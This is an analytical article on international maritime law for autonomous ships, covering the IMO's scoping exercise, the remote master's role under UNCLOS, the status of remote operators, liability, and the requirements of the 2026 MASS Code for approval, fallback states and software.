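These three questions were singled out because their answers affect other gaps in the rules, not because they arise in the most instruments. The remote operator appears in only four, fewer than manual operations do. But deciding whether that operator is a seafarer would determine whether STCW could cover the people steering the ship, whereas an agreed rule on manual valves would not close the other gaps. The three questions also depend on one another. If the master may work ashore, the control centre takes over part of the bridge's function, which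 strengthens the case for treating its staff as seafarers.

Terminology was nearly a fourth. The IMO discussed it among the high-priority issues and considered agreement on terms a policy decision too.

### One new code or many amendments

The working group preferred a single new instrument to amending each treaty to fill its gaps, and the MSC accepted this by consensus, according to The Maritime Executive. The IMO's two main reasons were that separate amendments might contradict one another and might cause confusion about how existing rules apply to conventional ships. As an example of a contradiction, the fire chapter might treat a control centre ashore as a control station while the navigation chapter did not. China expected most of the world's ships to remain conventional for a very long time, and thought it unwise to amend the existing rules on a large scale just to accommodate autonomous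 ones.

Finland wanted the rules for control centres in one dedicated text, because the centres affect all the instruments. In its review of the Polar Code, which adds requirements for ships in polar waters, it pointed out that such an add-on could not regulate remote control for shipping as a whole.

The reviews support this conclusion less firmly than the consensus suggests. At degree Three, they listed a new instrument as a possible remedy for 22 of the 29 instruments that needed any change, but as the only remedy for just four, SOLAS chapters III, IV, V and IX. For most of the rest, they left open whether to amend the existing instrument or write a new one. The outcome document is also unclear about the medium-priority group. Its text concludes that almost all of these instruments could be dealt with through individual amendments, but its table allows a new instrument for five of the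 eight.

A new code would not replace amendments altogether. "New instrument" was not given as a remedy for COLREG or the conventions on load lines, tonnage, and search and rescue at any degree of autonomy. According to the IMO's report of its meeting, the working group accepted that existing treaties might still need changes. The MSC kept the priority lists in case the IMO chose to amend treaty by treaty.

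The group wanted the code to be goal-based, stating the safety result and leaving the technical means open. IMO (2021) described a "MASS Code" with goals, functional requirements and regulations, suitable for all four degrees of autonomy. This format suits the gaps in the conventions because a crew with hoses or a fixed gas system can meet a rule that requires a ship to detect and put out an engine-room fire, while a rule about hoses has to change when the crew leaves.

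Delegations disagreed more about what to do before such a code could become binding. Some wanted interim guidelines because ships were already using the technology and binding rules could not take effect before 2028. The majority feared that guidelines would take people and time away from the binding rules. The group put both on its list of possible work to keep both options open.

### The Legal and Facilitation Committees

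The Legal Committee finished its own exercise in July 2021 and published the outcome as circular LEG.1/Circ.11. The committee's treaties deal mainly with liability and compensation, for example for oil spills, wrecks and injured passengers. Some worked as drafted and others might need interpretations or amendments, but the committee saw no need for a new instrument. The treaties shared familiar gaps concerning the roles of the master and the remote operator, liability, terminology and certificates.

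The result differs from the MSC's mostly because the treaties regulate different things. A safety rule requires someone on board to do something. The main convention on oil pollution makes the ship's registered owner liable whether or not anyone was at fault, so a victim does not have to establish who was steering. Removing the crew leaves that arrangement largely intact.

Liability for other accidents is less simple. The Comité Maritime International (CMI), a federation of national maritime law associations, had given the Legal Committee an early analysis of the committee's conventions. The CMI began a separate paper on liability in 2022, discussed a draft in Montreal in June 2023 and then set up a focus group to develop it. The resulting submission, CMI (2024), concerns maritime torts, which are civil wrongs involving ships at sea. Collisions are the usual example, and liability for them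 generally depends on fault. A favourable assessment of the Legal Committee's own treaties therefore did not settle who pays when an autonomous ship hits another.

The Facilitation Committee reviewed a single treaty, the 1965 convention on port formalities for ships, and published the outcome as circular FAL.5/Circ.49. The convention's standard forms include a crew list and a declaration of the crew's personal effects, and a ship without a crew would have nothing to enter on either.

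The committee's earlier work had already narrowed one of the MSC's 11 gaps. It had approved guidelines on electronic certificates with ordinary ships in mind. When Finland reviewed SOLAS chapter XI-1, it therefore concluded that the requirement to carry certificates on board needed no action for the time being.

The MSC, the Legal Committee and the Facilitation Committee set up a joint working group because the same terms appear in all three committees' treaties. The group held its third meeting in May 2024. The Legal Committee later changed its schedule for autonomous ships to match the MSC's revised dates, according to the International Union of Marine Insurance's *Report from IMO’s Legal Committee (LEG 112)*.

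### What the exercise missed

The most visible omission was STCW chapter VIII, on watchkeeping, which was not examined. The working group was not very worried, because it expected STCW to be among the later instruments to need attention.

The omission matters more than that response implies. Watchkeeping is one of the 11 shared gaps, and the IMO's list connects it to COLREG and to the navigation and radio chapters of SOLAS. Chapter VIII of STCW sets detailed rules for how officers keep a watch and how much rest they must have. Without reviewing it, the exercise could not establish whether one operator ashore may watch several ships at once, or whether fatigue limits written for a crew also protect an operator in an office.

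Finland raised a broader objection at the same meeting. It thought that the exercise had failed to capture several matters important to autonomous ships:

- how they would use AI and data,
- what standards their performance and their data would have to meet,
- how to test and certify their systems, and
- who would be accountable for them.

The IMO's report acknowledges that these would need work to ensure safe operation, but the group could not include them in the outcome. The group also expected its priorities to change because the technology was developing fast.

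Finland's objection concerns the design of the exercise. No existing rule specified how to test software that chooses a ship's course, so the form had no row for such tests. Although the method could find every place where a treaty relied on a person, it could not set the standard that a replacement would have to meet.

At degree Four, Japan's list of fire safety gaps consists of the word "ditto", and the Netherlands' entry on life-saving is identical to its entry for degree Three. Both countries recorded the absence of a crew at both degrees, but neither raised a question about the reliability of the system that would make the decisions at degree Four.

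## Who is responsible when no master is on board

The scoping exercise had left open who fills the role of master when the people in control are ashore. The IMO can decide this for its own treaties, but its answer also had to fit UNCLOS, which gives duties to masters and which the IMO cannot amend.

### What the law of the sea requires

Article 94 of UNCLOS sets out a flag State's duties for the ships it registers, including measures on manning and crew training. In his talk *Obemannade och autonoma fartyg ur ett rättsligt perspektiv*, the maritime law scholar Henrik Ringbom singled out the paragraph that causes problems for unmanned ships. It requires each ship to be "in the charge of a master and officers who possess appropriate qualifications" and to have a crew "appropriate in qualification and numbers for the type, size, machinery and equipment" of the ship. In taking these measures,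 the flag State must conform to generally accepted international regulations, which for ship safety are mostly the IMO's.

Under Article 98, a flag State must require its masters to help anyone they find in danger of being lost at sea, to go to the rescue of people in distress when they learn of them, and to help the other ship after a collision. Masters need not put their own ship, crew or passengers in serious danger, and they must go to a rescue only to the extent one can reasonably expect.

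Coastal states also have some authority over foreign ships. Foreign ships have a right of "innocent passage" through the territorial sea, a belt of up to 12 nautical miles along the coast, as long as they do not threaten the coastal state's peace, good order or security. The coastal state may regulate this passage, but under article 21 it may not impose its own rules on the manning, design or equipment of foreign ships unless those rules give effect to generally accepted international ones. It has much more freedom over its ports, where it can attach conditions to entry.

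### Whether a ship without a crew can comply

RSIS (2024), a Singapore school of international studies, wrote in a commentary on naval drones that Article 94 requires ships to be crewed, and treated this as an obstacle to classing such drones as ships at all. History supports this reading. Maritime law has adapted to steam and containers, but Carey (2017) observed that it developed over centuries on the assumption that ships have a crew on board. The negotiators who wrote "master and officers" in the 1970s were surely thinking of people on the ship.

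Losing the status of a ship would be serious, because UNCLOS grants rights of navigation to ships and vessels but defines neither word. *The legal status and operation of unmanned maritime vehicles*, by Veal, Tsimplis and Serdy, concluded that many unmanned craft may not qualify as ships or vessels, which leaves their builders and investors unsure where the craft may go. Movaghar (2023) called this the first obvious challenge for autonomous merchant ships. But Veal and his colleagues were writing about mostly small craft that do limited jobs, and a registered cargo ship of several thousand tons is much easier to classify as a ship. The RSIS argument also has the logic backwards, since article 94 sets out states' duties toward their ships and isn't a test of what a ship is, so a freighter that sails with too few officers is badly run but still a ship.

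The argument that a crewless ship can comply starts from the wording. The paragraph on masters and crews requires a master to be in charge but doesn't say that the master or crew must be on board. The paragraph just before it does use the words "on board", for charts and navigational equipment, so the drafters could have done the same for masters and crews. The size of the crew must be appropriate to the ship's type and equipment, and if the equipment does all the work, the appropriate number could be zero. Carey similarly asked whether an unmanned ship could supply "functional equivalents" of a master, a crew and a pilot.

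This reading is the better one for a ship that someone steers from ashore, because a qualified person is still in charge and only their location is new. The reading gets weaker as that person's role shrinks. Ringbom's *Regulating autonomous ships* (2019) separates how autonomous a ship is from how many people are aboard, which people tend to confuse. Software may steer a fully crewed ship, and a person may control an empty one remotely at every moment. On this argument, Article 94 can allow an empty ship but not one that nobody is in charge of, however generously one reads the words about numbers. Ringbom thought in 2019 that the IMO's work had so far failed to address the most important and complex regulatory challenges.

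Article 98, the duty to help people in distress at sea, is harder to satisfy by interpretation. The treaty demands only what can reasonably be expected of a master, so a remote master who diverts the ship, relays the distress call and stands by until help comes arguably complies. But the limits in article 98 were meant for a captain facing a storm or a fire. An owner who orders a ship with no means of lifting anyone out of the water makes the limit permanent. Each such ship may be lawful, but together they make the duty much less useful.

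### The joint working group

The Maritime Safety, Legal and Facilitation Committees gave the question to their joint working group. The group took up liability and the responsibilities of master and crew at its first session, in September 2022, according to *MASS*, Elsayed's article for The Nautical Institute. Elsayed, a captain, urged caution about where the master should be and wanted adequate crewing as a precaution, even while autonomous ships were experimental.

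The second session, in April 2023, produced the main answers. IMO's *Joint MSC-LEG-FAL Working Group on Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS-JWG) 2nd session* (2023) records that an autonomous ship should have a human master responsible for it, whatever its mode of operation or level of autonomy. The master might not need to be on board, depending on the technology and whether anyone else is on board, but should always have the means to intervene when necessary. These points fit article 94 closely, since they put someone in charge of every ship and the article does not say the master must be on board.

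The group also considered whether one master could be responsible for several autonomous ships at once. It supported the idea in principle and left the conditions to the committees. The MSC agreed in June 2023, but no detailed discussion of the conditions followed. In March 2025 Germany circulated a draft paper to its EU partners, published as the Council of the European Union's *Proposed Amendments to chapter 15 (Human Element) of the MASS Code* (2025). The listed sponsors were Germany, Britain, the Netherlands, Spain and three professional and labour bodies. They pointed out that nobody had yet worked out when one master could safely command several ships, and proposed postponing the question until the voluntary code was in use.

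Fifty-five states attended the third session, in May 2024. According to IMO's *Report of the MSC-LEG-FAL Joint Working Group on Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* (2024), the session's one new agreement was that the master's overriding responsibility and authority cannot be delegated, but certain tasks can. Most of the debate was about ships with people aboard and the master ashore. If the connection fails, the people aboard have no master. Some delegates suggested that a person aboard with a master's qualifications could take over until the link returned, but others doubted that qualifications were enough. Delegates also worried that command could change several times a day because masters ashore work in shifts, though this already happens on ferries.

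The group could not agree on this and passed it to the MSC. It thought further discussion of remote crews' competence should wait until the Code was finished, and it declared its own work plan complete.

### What the Code settles about the master

The Code that the MSC adopted in May 2026 includes most of these answers. Under IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026), a human master, on board or at a remote operations centre, is responsible for the ship in every mode of operation and must have the means to intervene. Several masters may take turns during one voyage, but only one may be responsible at any moment, and each new master needs enough time and information to understand the ship's situation before taking over. These provisions all use "should" because the Code is voluntary.

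The Code settles the question that the joint group could not resolve. If crew or anyone else is on board, the master should be there too. This removes the arrangement that had caused the most difficulty in the scoping exercise, in which the seafarers are aboard and their master is not. Operators ashore may still steer a ship with people on board.

The rule covers "persons", and the Code elsewhere mentions pilots, maintenance workers and people in distress as outsiders who may deal with the ship. Read literally, the rule would apply to a crewless ship that picks up a survivor, in keeping with article 98, because the ship then has a person on board and no master. It would also apply if a technician stayed aboard for a day's voyage. A flag State could reasonably treat these cases as exceptions, but the Code's rules on the master do not provide for them.

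The Code also does not list the tasks that a master may delegate. The MSC decided at the same session that separate provisions on delegation were unnecessary "at this stage". The Code does imply that some tasks stay with the master, since a navigation system should not use a voyage plan until the master has approved it, and the master should receive the ship's alerts at all times.

The Code allows each ship only one master at a time but does not limit how many ships one master may have. It expressly allows a remote operations centre to run several ships, with a separate manning document for each and a master plan, approved by the flag States concerned, that shows how the centre will share out its watches. The emergency provisions come closest to limiting the number of ships per master. During an emergency, the master and other designated operators should be able to take control of the ship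 until the emergency is over. A master responsible for two ships could do this for one but would have to leave the other to somebody else, which is hard to reconcile with a responsibility that nobody may delegate.

Friedman (2026) argues in *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, a legal analysis of the draft, that the Code contradicts itself by defining "autonomous" as working without human intervention and then requiring human oversight. But the adopted definition covers only equipment that can determine its actions without intervention "under specified conditions", and a person can supervise such equipment without taking part in each decision. Friedman is right about the practical effect, though. Operators must always be able and ready to take over, so the Code does not provide for unsupervised ships.

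### Whether a remote operator is a seafarer

The scoping exercise had also left open whether STCW covers a remote operator. In June 2023 the MSC accepted a common position, reported by MarineLink, that STCW covers anyone aboard an autonomous ship but not masters and operators at a remote operations centre. Under that position, the new code would have to set training and certification requirements for remote masters and operators, based on STCW. It should also address certain STCW watchkeeping principles, whether or not the convention applied.

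The 2026 Code follows this on competence. Remote operators at every level should have qualifications no lower than STCW requires, plus training in remote operation. It calls them "qualified" persons and reserves the term "onboard crew" for people physically on the ship. Two further provisions go beyond the 2023 position, and both leave the choice to the "Administration", meaning the government of the flag State:

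- **Regulation II/14.1.2** allows it to consider the STCW training and watchkeeping standards for the roles in a remote operations centre.
- **Regulation II/14.1.3** allows it to regard the centre as a location directly associated with the bridge, or as part of the machinery space, so that STCW's watchkeeping provisions may also apply to remote operators.

The phrase about a directly associated location comes from STCW, which requires an officer on navigational watch to be physically present on the bridge or in a place directly associated with it, such as the chartroom. On an ordinary ship that place is a few steps away. An empty bridge would otherwise breach this rule, and a voluntary code cannot override a binding convention. Regulation II/14.1.3 avoids the breach by letting a flag State treat an office in another country as a place directly associated with the bridge.

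One delegation objected to this at MSC 111. According to IMO, it said the two provisions should not change mandatory requirements such as those on bridge watchkeeping, although it accepted that interpretations might vary. It argued that states did not yet have enough experience of remote operations centres to decide whether one could count as associated with the bridge. It said they should assess this carefully during the experience-building phase, when they apply the voluntary Code and report on the results. The MSC sent the matter to its working group, which reaffirmed both provisions.

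The objection is a good one, because the watchkeeping rules are in chapter VIII of STCW, which the scoping exercise had failed to review. The IMO was therefore stretching a rule that it had not yet examined for this purpose. The majority can reply that the Code permits this reading without requiring it, and that nobody can gain experience of remote watches if they are all unlawful. But if each flag State can choose whether to adopt the reading, the same job can have two different legal positions. One operator may be keeping an STCW watch while a colleague at the next desk, running a ship under another flag, is not. An inspector in a foreign port does not have to accept the flag State's reading either.

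The MSC agreed on three steps for training, certification and watchkeeping, for crews both aboard and ashore:

1. The voluntary Code contains high-level provisions.
2. The IMO writes guidance during the experience-building phase.
3. Mandatory standards follow later in "an appropriate IMO instrument".

The last phrase leaves open whether that instrument will be STCW, and so whether remote operators will count as seafarers under IMO law. Meanwhile, the Code brings the two careers closer by allowing a flag State to accept remote work as equivalent to time at sea when an officer renews a certificate.

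Even a clear answer under STCW would not settle remote operators' working conditions. The main treaty on seafarers' wages, hours and repatriation is an International Labour Organization (ILO) treaty, and it defines a seafarer as someone who works on board a ship. According to the draft paper of March 2025, the MSC has treated remote operators' labour and social rights as a matter for the ILO. The joint working group had thought that any common project with the ILO would first need a concrete proposal to the IMO's committees.

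### A control centre in another country

UNCLOS makes the flag State responsible for the ship and its master, and gives it jurisdiction over both. This is simple while the master is on the ship, but a remote operations centre may be in another state's territory. One delegation told the joint working group that such a centre cannot be considered an extension of the flag State's territory in the way a ship sometimes is.

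The Legal Committee discussed this at its 111th session and favoured the ISM Code on safety management as a model for the centres. Flag States already audit shipping companies' offices abroad under that code, and the committee identified no specific legal obstacle to auditing the centres in the same way. It accepted that the flag State and the host country would need to make arrangements with each other for effective oversight, and expected to deal with these once real cases arose. The 2026 Code adopts this model and requires each centre to have a certificate for every ship it operates. The flag State or a body it recognises issues the certificate after a survey.

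Under article 97 of UNCLOS, a ship's master or anyone else in the ship's service may be prosecuted over a collision on the high seas only by the flag State or their own state of nationality. If that rule covers remote operators, the country an operator was working from could not prosecute unless it was also one of those two states. The joint working group heard concerns about jurisdiction in general and saw no need to pursue them.

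### Entry into other states' waters

Coastal states have kept discretion over autonomous ships in their waters. When it adopted the Code, the MSC urged governments to facilitate the safe operation of these ships, provided the governments are satisfied that the ships comply with the Code and with "any additional measures necessary" for safety within their jurisdictions. One state at MSC 111 also reiterated its right to regulate the entry of autonomous ships into its waters.

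Article 21 determines how far that right extends. A coastal state that bars a foreign ship from its territorial sea because the ship has no crew is applying a rule about manning, and it may do so only if the rule gives effect to generally accepted international standards. SOLAS and STCW, which were written for crewed ships, currently give the state a respectable case. The Code, while it remains voluntary, is weaker evidence of what states generally accept. Once the Code is binding under SOLAS, a ship that complies with it should have the stronger claim to pass.

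Friedman also notes that an autonomous ship's sensors may gather information as it passes along a coast. Under article 19 of UNCLOS, passage is not innocent if the ship is collecting information to the prejudice of the coastal state's defence or security. Ordinary ships carry radar and cameras too, but a ship that streams everything it detects to an office abroad invites more suspicion. Friedman wonders, too, whether a spill caused by software would count as pollution, since UNCLOS defines pollution as something that humans introduce into the sea. This worry seems overdone, because the definition includes indirect introduction, and people would still have loaded the oil and sent the ship out.

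### Who pays

Under a 1910 convention that many maritime countries apply, each ship in a collision pays in proportion to its share of the blame, and if the cause remains in doubt, each bears its own damage. The United States never joined the convention. Its courts use the Pennsylvania rule, which presumes a ship liable if it broke a regulation meant to prevent that kind of collision. *Hey, if you’re here, who’s steering the ship?*, in the Yale Review of International Studies, points out that the cause of a collision may be hard to attribute when one ship was autonomous.

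Most collision claims depend on what somebody on a bridge did or failed to do, and the shipowner is liable for that person's negligence. This still works when the master is ashore, but less well if the software chose the course, the operator had no reason to step in and the owner had bought a certified system. Nobody may have been negligent, and then the victim gets nothing. The Code makes it a little easier to prove what happened, because ships should log enough data to reconstruct events, including automated decisions. They should keep that data for at least 30 days, but the 1910 convention allows two years for bringing a claim.

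The Code also adds a possible defendant, because a separate company may run the remote operations centre for the shipowner. A 1976 convention lets a ship's owners, managers and operators cap what they pay after an accident. A great deal of money could depend on whether a company that steers ships from an office counts as an "operator" under that convention.

At MSC 111, the state that asserted its right to control entry also wanted the Code's preamble to emphasise liability, including possible strict liability for ships at higher levels of autonomy. Strict liability, which already applies to oil spills from tankers, does not require proof of fault. It is attractive here because a harbour with a damaged quay would not have to find the flaw in a ship's navigation program.

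Starting strict liability at a "higher level" of autonomy has two problems. First, someone has to define that level, and the Code has replaced the four degrees of autonomy with modes of operation, which may change during a voyage. The owner's liability would then change too, perhaps a few minutes before a collision. Second, strict liability suits some victims better than others. A damaged harbour did nothing to cause the accident, but another ship may well have, and a rule that always held the autonomous ship's owner liable would reward bad seamanship by the crewed ship. A sensible rule would apply strict liability to damage to people and property ashore and leave collisions between ships to the rules on fault.

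The adopted preamble requires autonomous ships to conform to UNCLOS but does not mention liability. The Legal Committee handles that subject, and it approved its own road map for autonomous ships at its 111th session and agreed a revised one at its 113th. The joint working group had also left the committee the question of who is liable when a connection fails. After adopting the Code, the MSC invited the committee to note it but did not ask for any rule on liability. For now, if a crewless ship damages a quay, the quay's owner has to claim under national law.

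## What the Code for autonomous ships requires

One of the Code's 24 chapters contains most of its provisions on masters and remote operators. The others cover how a shipowner gets an autonomous ship approved, what the ship should be able to do, and how it should behave when something fails. The MSC adopted the Code in resolution MSC.595(111) and invited governments to give effect to it on 1 July 2026. The Code is voluntary, but a flag State that applies it will in practice treat each "should" as a condition for a certificate.

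### Which ships it covers

The Code applies to cargo ships under chapter I of SOLAS, generally those of 500 gross tonnage or more on international voyages, and to the remote operations centres that serve them. The resolution invites governments to apply it to smaller autonomous ships as far as practicable. The Code does not cover passenger ships, high-speed cargo craft, warships or government ships on non-commercial service. Because passenger ships were excluded, the drafters did not have to work out how to evacuate passengers with no crew, a problem the Netherlands had raised in the scoping exercise.

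Under the preamble, a ship is autonomous only if remote or autonomous technology replaces or augments work that the crew would otherwise do on board. More automation is not enough by itself. This test is loose, since an ordinary autopilot augments a helmsman's work.

The Code applies to each function separately, even with people on board. If software handles only the navigation of a fully crewed ship, the navigation chapter applies, and the crew can still handle the anchor under the ordinary rules.

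The flag State decides whether the Code applies to a ship, based on whether it considers compliance with other instruments "impracticable or insufficient". One flag State could therefore apply the Code to a crewed ship with self-navigating software, while another might decide that SOLAS is enough for an identical ship. The Code keeps the scoping exercise's broad definition of an autonomous ship, but chapter 2 narrows it by adding that "MASS" means a ship to which the Code applies.

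The Code supplements SOLAS without replacing any of it. Most of the technical chapters start from the SOLAS requirements and add to them. If a ship meets a SOLAS requirement in a different way under the Code, the flag State should record the exemption or equivalent arrangement on the ship's SOLAS certificate. Legal permission to depart from a binding rule still has to come from SOLAS.

### The three parts

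- **Part I** (chapters 1 to 4) contains the purpose, scope and definitions.
- **Part II** (chapters 5 to 15) applies to every ship under the Code. It covers certificates, approval, risk assessment, operating limits, system design, software, safety management, security, alerts, manning and maintenance.
- **Part III** (chapters 16 to 24) covers particular functions: navigation, connectivity, remote operations, stability, fire, search and rescue, cargo, anchoring and mooring, and machinery.

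The IMO's report of the session describes parts I and II as prescriptive, meaning that they specify what people have to do, and part III as goal-based. The prescriptive label fits the chapter on certificates, which specifies documents, surveys and forms, but it fits the chapter on system design poorly. That chapter's whole rule on robustness is one sentence, to the effect that systems should be robust and work effectively in adverse conditions. A more useful distinction is that part II applies in every case, while a flag State may waive chapters of part III that do not suit the ship.

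Part III has some surprising gaps. The scoping exercise had concluded that, at degree Three, only a new instrument would work for four SOLAS chapters. The Code has counterparts to the chapters on navigation and safety management, but none to those on life-saving appliances and radio. The closest it comes to covering radio is a line in the remote operations chapter about being able to communicate through the ship. The owner of a crewless ship still has to deal with SOLAS rules on lifeboats and qualified radio personnel, presumably by getting exemptions from the flag State.

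Under the search and rescue chapter, the ship should have a plan that enables the master to help people in distress, a safe place to accommodate them and a way for them to talk to the remote operations centre. Any rescue equipment should be safe to use without a crew. But the chapter doesn't call for any additional equipment, so the Netherlands' question about how such a ship would get people out of the water is still largely unanswered.

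Japan had asked whether a ship with nobody aboard needs the same fire protection as other ships. The Code keeps all relevant SOLAS fire requirements and adds others. For example, a fire in a single compartment that has no direct link to the control of the ship should not cause a loss of control.

### From a goal to an expected performance

Part III has three levels. A goal states the result, functional requirements state what the ship has to be able to do to reach it, and "expected performances" describe how a ship shows that it meets a requirement. The navigation chapter divides the work into voyage planning, situational awareness, avoiding collisions and groundings, and following the route. For collisions, the levels look like this:

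| Level | Content |
|---|---|
| Goal | Safe navigation |
| Functional requirement | The system has a means of acting under COLREG to avoid collisions, groundings and striking fixed objects |
| Expected performance 1 | Decisions to change course or speed are timely and within safe operating limits |
| Expected performance 2 | Any avoiding action follows from an assessment of the risk |
| Expected performance 3 | The action does not create another intolerable risk to the ship, other ships or the sea |

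An older type of rule is easier to check. SOLAS requires a ship's main steering gear to swing the rudder from 35 degrees on one side to 30 degrees on the other in no more than 28 seconds, which a surveyor can time. The Code's navigation chapter has no such figure for detection range, reaction time or passing distance. The definitions don't help much either, since the Code defines an intolerable risk as one that is neither negligible nor tolerable.

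A ship meets a functional requirement if it meets all the expected performances attached to it. The company can also show that part or all of the design complies with existing IMO instruments and use the expected performances only for the rest. This saves work on largely conventional ships.

The chapters on connectivity, on anchoring and mooring, and on machinery have no expected performances. Some of their requirements are still specific enough to test. For example, the link between ship and shore should keep its full capacity after any single failure. Others are too vague to test, such as the requirement that mooring arrangements "allow the safe conduct of these operations". On a literal reading, any ship would meet that requirement automatically, because there are no expected performances to fail. The drafters can't have meant this, so the flag State has to decide what counts as proof.

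### One ship through approval

Suppose a company wants to run a crewless container ship between two North Sea countries. Software will navigate, and operators on shore will supervise. The company has to go through five steps with the flag State: preliminary design, preliminary approval, testing, final approval and operation. The steps may overlap.

The company begins with a concept of operations, which describes what the ship will do, where it will sail, and which tasks software and people will each do. Every later assessment starts from this document. The company also submits a first risk assessment and an "approval basis", which contains the requirements the finished ship must satisfy. Under the Code, the approval basis is expected to change a good deal as the project proceeds.

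The concept of operations sets the ship's operational envelope, the conditions in which the ship as a whole can work safely. These could include wind, visibility, traffic, and sea areas with adequate communications. The Code's template for the document allows no more than "X" ships within six nautical miles, and the company has to fill in the X. Each system also has its own limits, called its operational design domain. For instance, a camera might work only in daylight, while the ship can still sail at night by radar. Every autonomous or remotely operated system should be able to detect whether it is within its own limits.

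The next step is a full risk assessment, which should cover broken parts, cyber incidents, software failures and harm from unforeseen interactions between systems. The company should design out hazards where it can and add independent layers of protection against the rest, in proportion to the risk. The opening paragraph of the risk chapter mentions risks to people on board, the environment and the autonomous ship itself, but not to other ships. Friedman similarly complained that the draft dealt more with cyber risks to autonomous ships than with risks that those ships create. The Code does protect other ships elsewhere, including in its chapter on system design, but the risk chapter is the obvious place to require a company to consider vessels its ship might hit, such as fishing boats.

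For preliminary approval, the company also has to produce:

- a task allocation summary, which shows how people and machines share the work in normal, abnormal and emergency conditions, and from which the flag State can judge the operators' workload,
- a regulatory gap analysis, which lists every departure from the existing rules and justifies it, and
- a verification and validation plan, which explains how the company will test the autonomous and remote functions.

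Testing must cover wrong and unexpected inputs, faults, and how the ship responds to them. The Code recommends using models or simulation before a full-scale trial, but simulation cannot replace the trial. Remote operators should take part in testing under realistic conditions.

The ship may start operating during this stage with a provisional certificate, once the company has tested the individual systems and the flag State has accepted any simulation results. The certificate limits the trials to a set period and area, and the ship should have extra protection, such as a different mode of operation from the final one. The container ship, for example, could carry a crew. Under the adopted text, the flag State issues the provisional certificate, even though the test area may be in another country's waters. Before adoption, some delegates at MSC 111 were unsure whether the flag State or the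 coastal State should issue it.

For final approval, the company submits its evidence with a summary of why the ship is as safe as the rules require. It also proposes which surveys its new systems will need. The standard for the whole process is the level of safety, security and environmental protection "expected of a conventional ship". The Code does not express this as an accident rate, and the company and the flag State have to agree on more specific criteria.

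Approval also depends on how the company operates the ship. If the company later changes its concept of operations, it should repeat the affected part of the risk assessment. In the Code's example, a centre's operators are approved to control one ship, and adding a second may mean rechecking the assumptions behind that approval.

### When a system or link fails

The Code defines several states for a ship when something goes wrong. If one of the container ship's radars fails but the others can compensate, the ship is in a "degraded state" and can continue, because it is still within its operational envelope. If it leaves the envelope, for example because fog is thicker than the envelope allows, it should enter a "fallback state" that the company has defined and tested in advance. If the fallback fails, a contingency plan applies. A ship that is outside its envelope and has not reached a fallback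 state is in an "unsafe state".

The Code does not prescribe what a ship does in a fallback state. This is sensible, since stopping may be safe in open water but dangerous in a busy channel. A ship may need several fallback states, and at least one should always be available. The ship's response should avoid harm to people, other ships, infrastructure and the environment, and someone ashore or the system should be able to drop the anchor. The chapter on system design also uses "fallback state" for continued operation at reduced performance, which the Code elsewhere calls a degraded state.

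Losing the link to its control centre is the hardest failure for a crewless ship to handle. The company should rank its data so that the most important still gets through when capacity drops, and it should monitor the link against stated requirements. The ship should have a separate way to cut off the control centre if someone breaks into the centre's systems. After cutting the centre off, the ship should enter a fallback state or pass to another control location until a secure centre is available.

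The Code otherwise relies on people who can always step in, but nobody ashore can override a crewless ship while the link is down. Its behavior then depends entirely on the response that the company programmed and the flag State approved. The fallback tests are therefore arguably the most important in the process, but the Code does not specify how many a ship should pass.

### The certificates

An approved ship receives a MASS Safety Certificate in addition to its SOLAS certificates. The flag State, or a body it recognises (usually a classification society), issues the certificate. An attached record describes the concept of operations, the operating limits, the fallback states, the division of tasks, the authorised departures from the rules and the approved control centres. Ticked boxes on the certificate show which chapters of part III the flag State has applied.

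A remote operations centre has its own certificate, and the attached record describes the communications equipment, its quality of service and any restrictions on the centre. If a centre loses its certificate, the flag State should review the effect on the ship and on the centre's certificates for other ships.

Both kinds of certificate require an initial survey, annual and intermediate checks, and a renewal survey. They lapse if the ship changes flag, and the new flag State should issue its own only when it is fully satisfied that the ship complies. This helps prevent an owner from transferring a lenient approval from one country to another, but the owner can still stay with the lenient flag.

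### Software and AI

The IMO's announcement, *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026), describes the Code as supporting "AI-enabled" ships. The Code itself mentions only software, not AI. It is meant to be technology neutral, so the same provisions cover a collision-avoidance program with hand-written rules and one that learned from examples.

Chapter 10 of the Code reads like a set of eight AI principles: proportionality, reliability, safety and security, transparency and explainability, accountability, robustness, controllability, and unintended bias. The provision on bias is a single sentence with no example. Bias might matter on a ship if developers had trained an image recogniser mostly on large steel ships and it missed small wooden ones.

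Explainability is the most demanding principle for machine learning. Under the Code, software should be explainable at every stage of its operational life and "for all decision-making processes", but an engineer often cannot say why a neural network classified a particular shape as a buoy. The Code's next sentence is easier to satisfy because it focuses on whether the relevant staff understand the technology and whether its data sources and design procedures can be audited. One flag State could therefore accept good documentation while another requires explanations of individual decisions.

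Under the provisions on verification, companies should test the software's reliability and robustness throughout its life, and people should be able to audit it and trace it to whoever developed, deployed or operates it. The chapter suggests using software quality standards and lists several, including the IEC 61508 series on the safety of programmable electronic systems and the classification societies' requirements for computer-based systems. None of the listed standards is specifically about machine learning.

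The Code does not set a maximum error rate for recognising other ships or a minimum amount of testing at sea. It also has no rule on whether a system may keep learning after approval. Under chapter 9, systems should be able to adapt to changing environments, while under chapter 10 software should perform consistently. A navigation system that updated itself during a voyage could have difficulty meeting both provisions.

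The Code only partly answers Finland's 2021 complaint that the scoping exercise had failed to deal with AI, data, testing and accountability. It sets out who tests, when, and with what documents, but mostly leaves open how good the result has to be.

Software updates can require a new survey, because the Code counts any software replacement or update that may affect a system's compatibility, security or stability as a major modification. The company should also re-evaluate the concept of operations after any software change. The company will often be the first to judge whether an update is significant enough to report, and a small change to a learned model can alter its behaviour in ways that are hard to predict.

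Crew and remote operators should be able to understand the system's outputs, check its decisions where appropriate and override it. They should have ample time to understand the situation before taking over. The override for navigation should be simple, immediate and independent of the system it controls. Friedman was unsure from the draft whether a remote operations centre could itself run without people. The adopted Code defines a remote operator as a "qualified person", but companies also have to state whether each human or software "agent" is on board or remote. Software ashore could therefore steer the ship, as long as a person supervises it.

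### The case for and against goal-based rules

Goal-based rules can outlast the technology in use when they are written. A rule that specified today's cameras might be out of date before it took effect, because amendments to SOLAS take so long, but a rule that requires adequate awareness of the ship's surroundings would still apply if something replaced the cameras. DNV's *IMO MSC 111* presents the Code as part of the effort to keep regulation in step with shipping technology. DNV is a classification society, and such societies do much of the case-by-case assessment that this approach requires, so it has a stake in the approach. Some delegations at MSC 111 also warned against creating unintended barriers while technology and experience were still developing, and avoiding such barriers is one of the Code's objectives.

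The drafters also had little choice but to leave out numerical limits. In 2026 nobody had enough experience with crewless cargo ships to justify a particular detection range or error rate, and a number chosen too early might have favored the wrong design.

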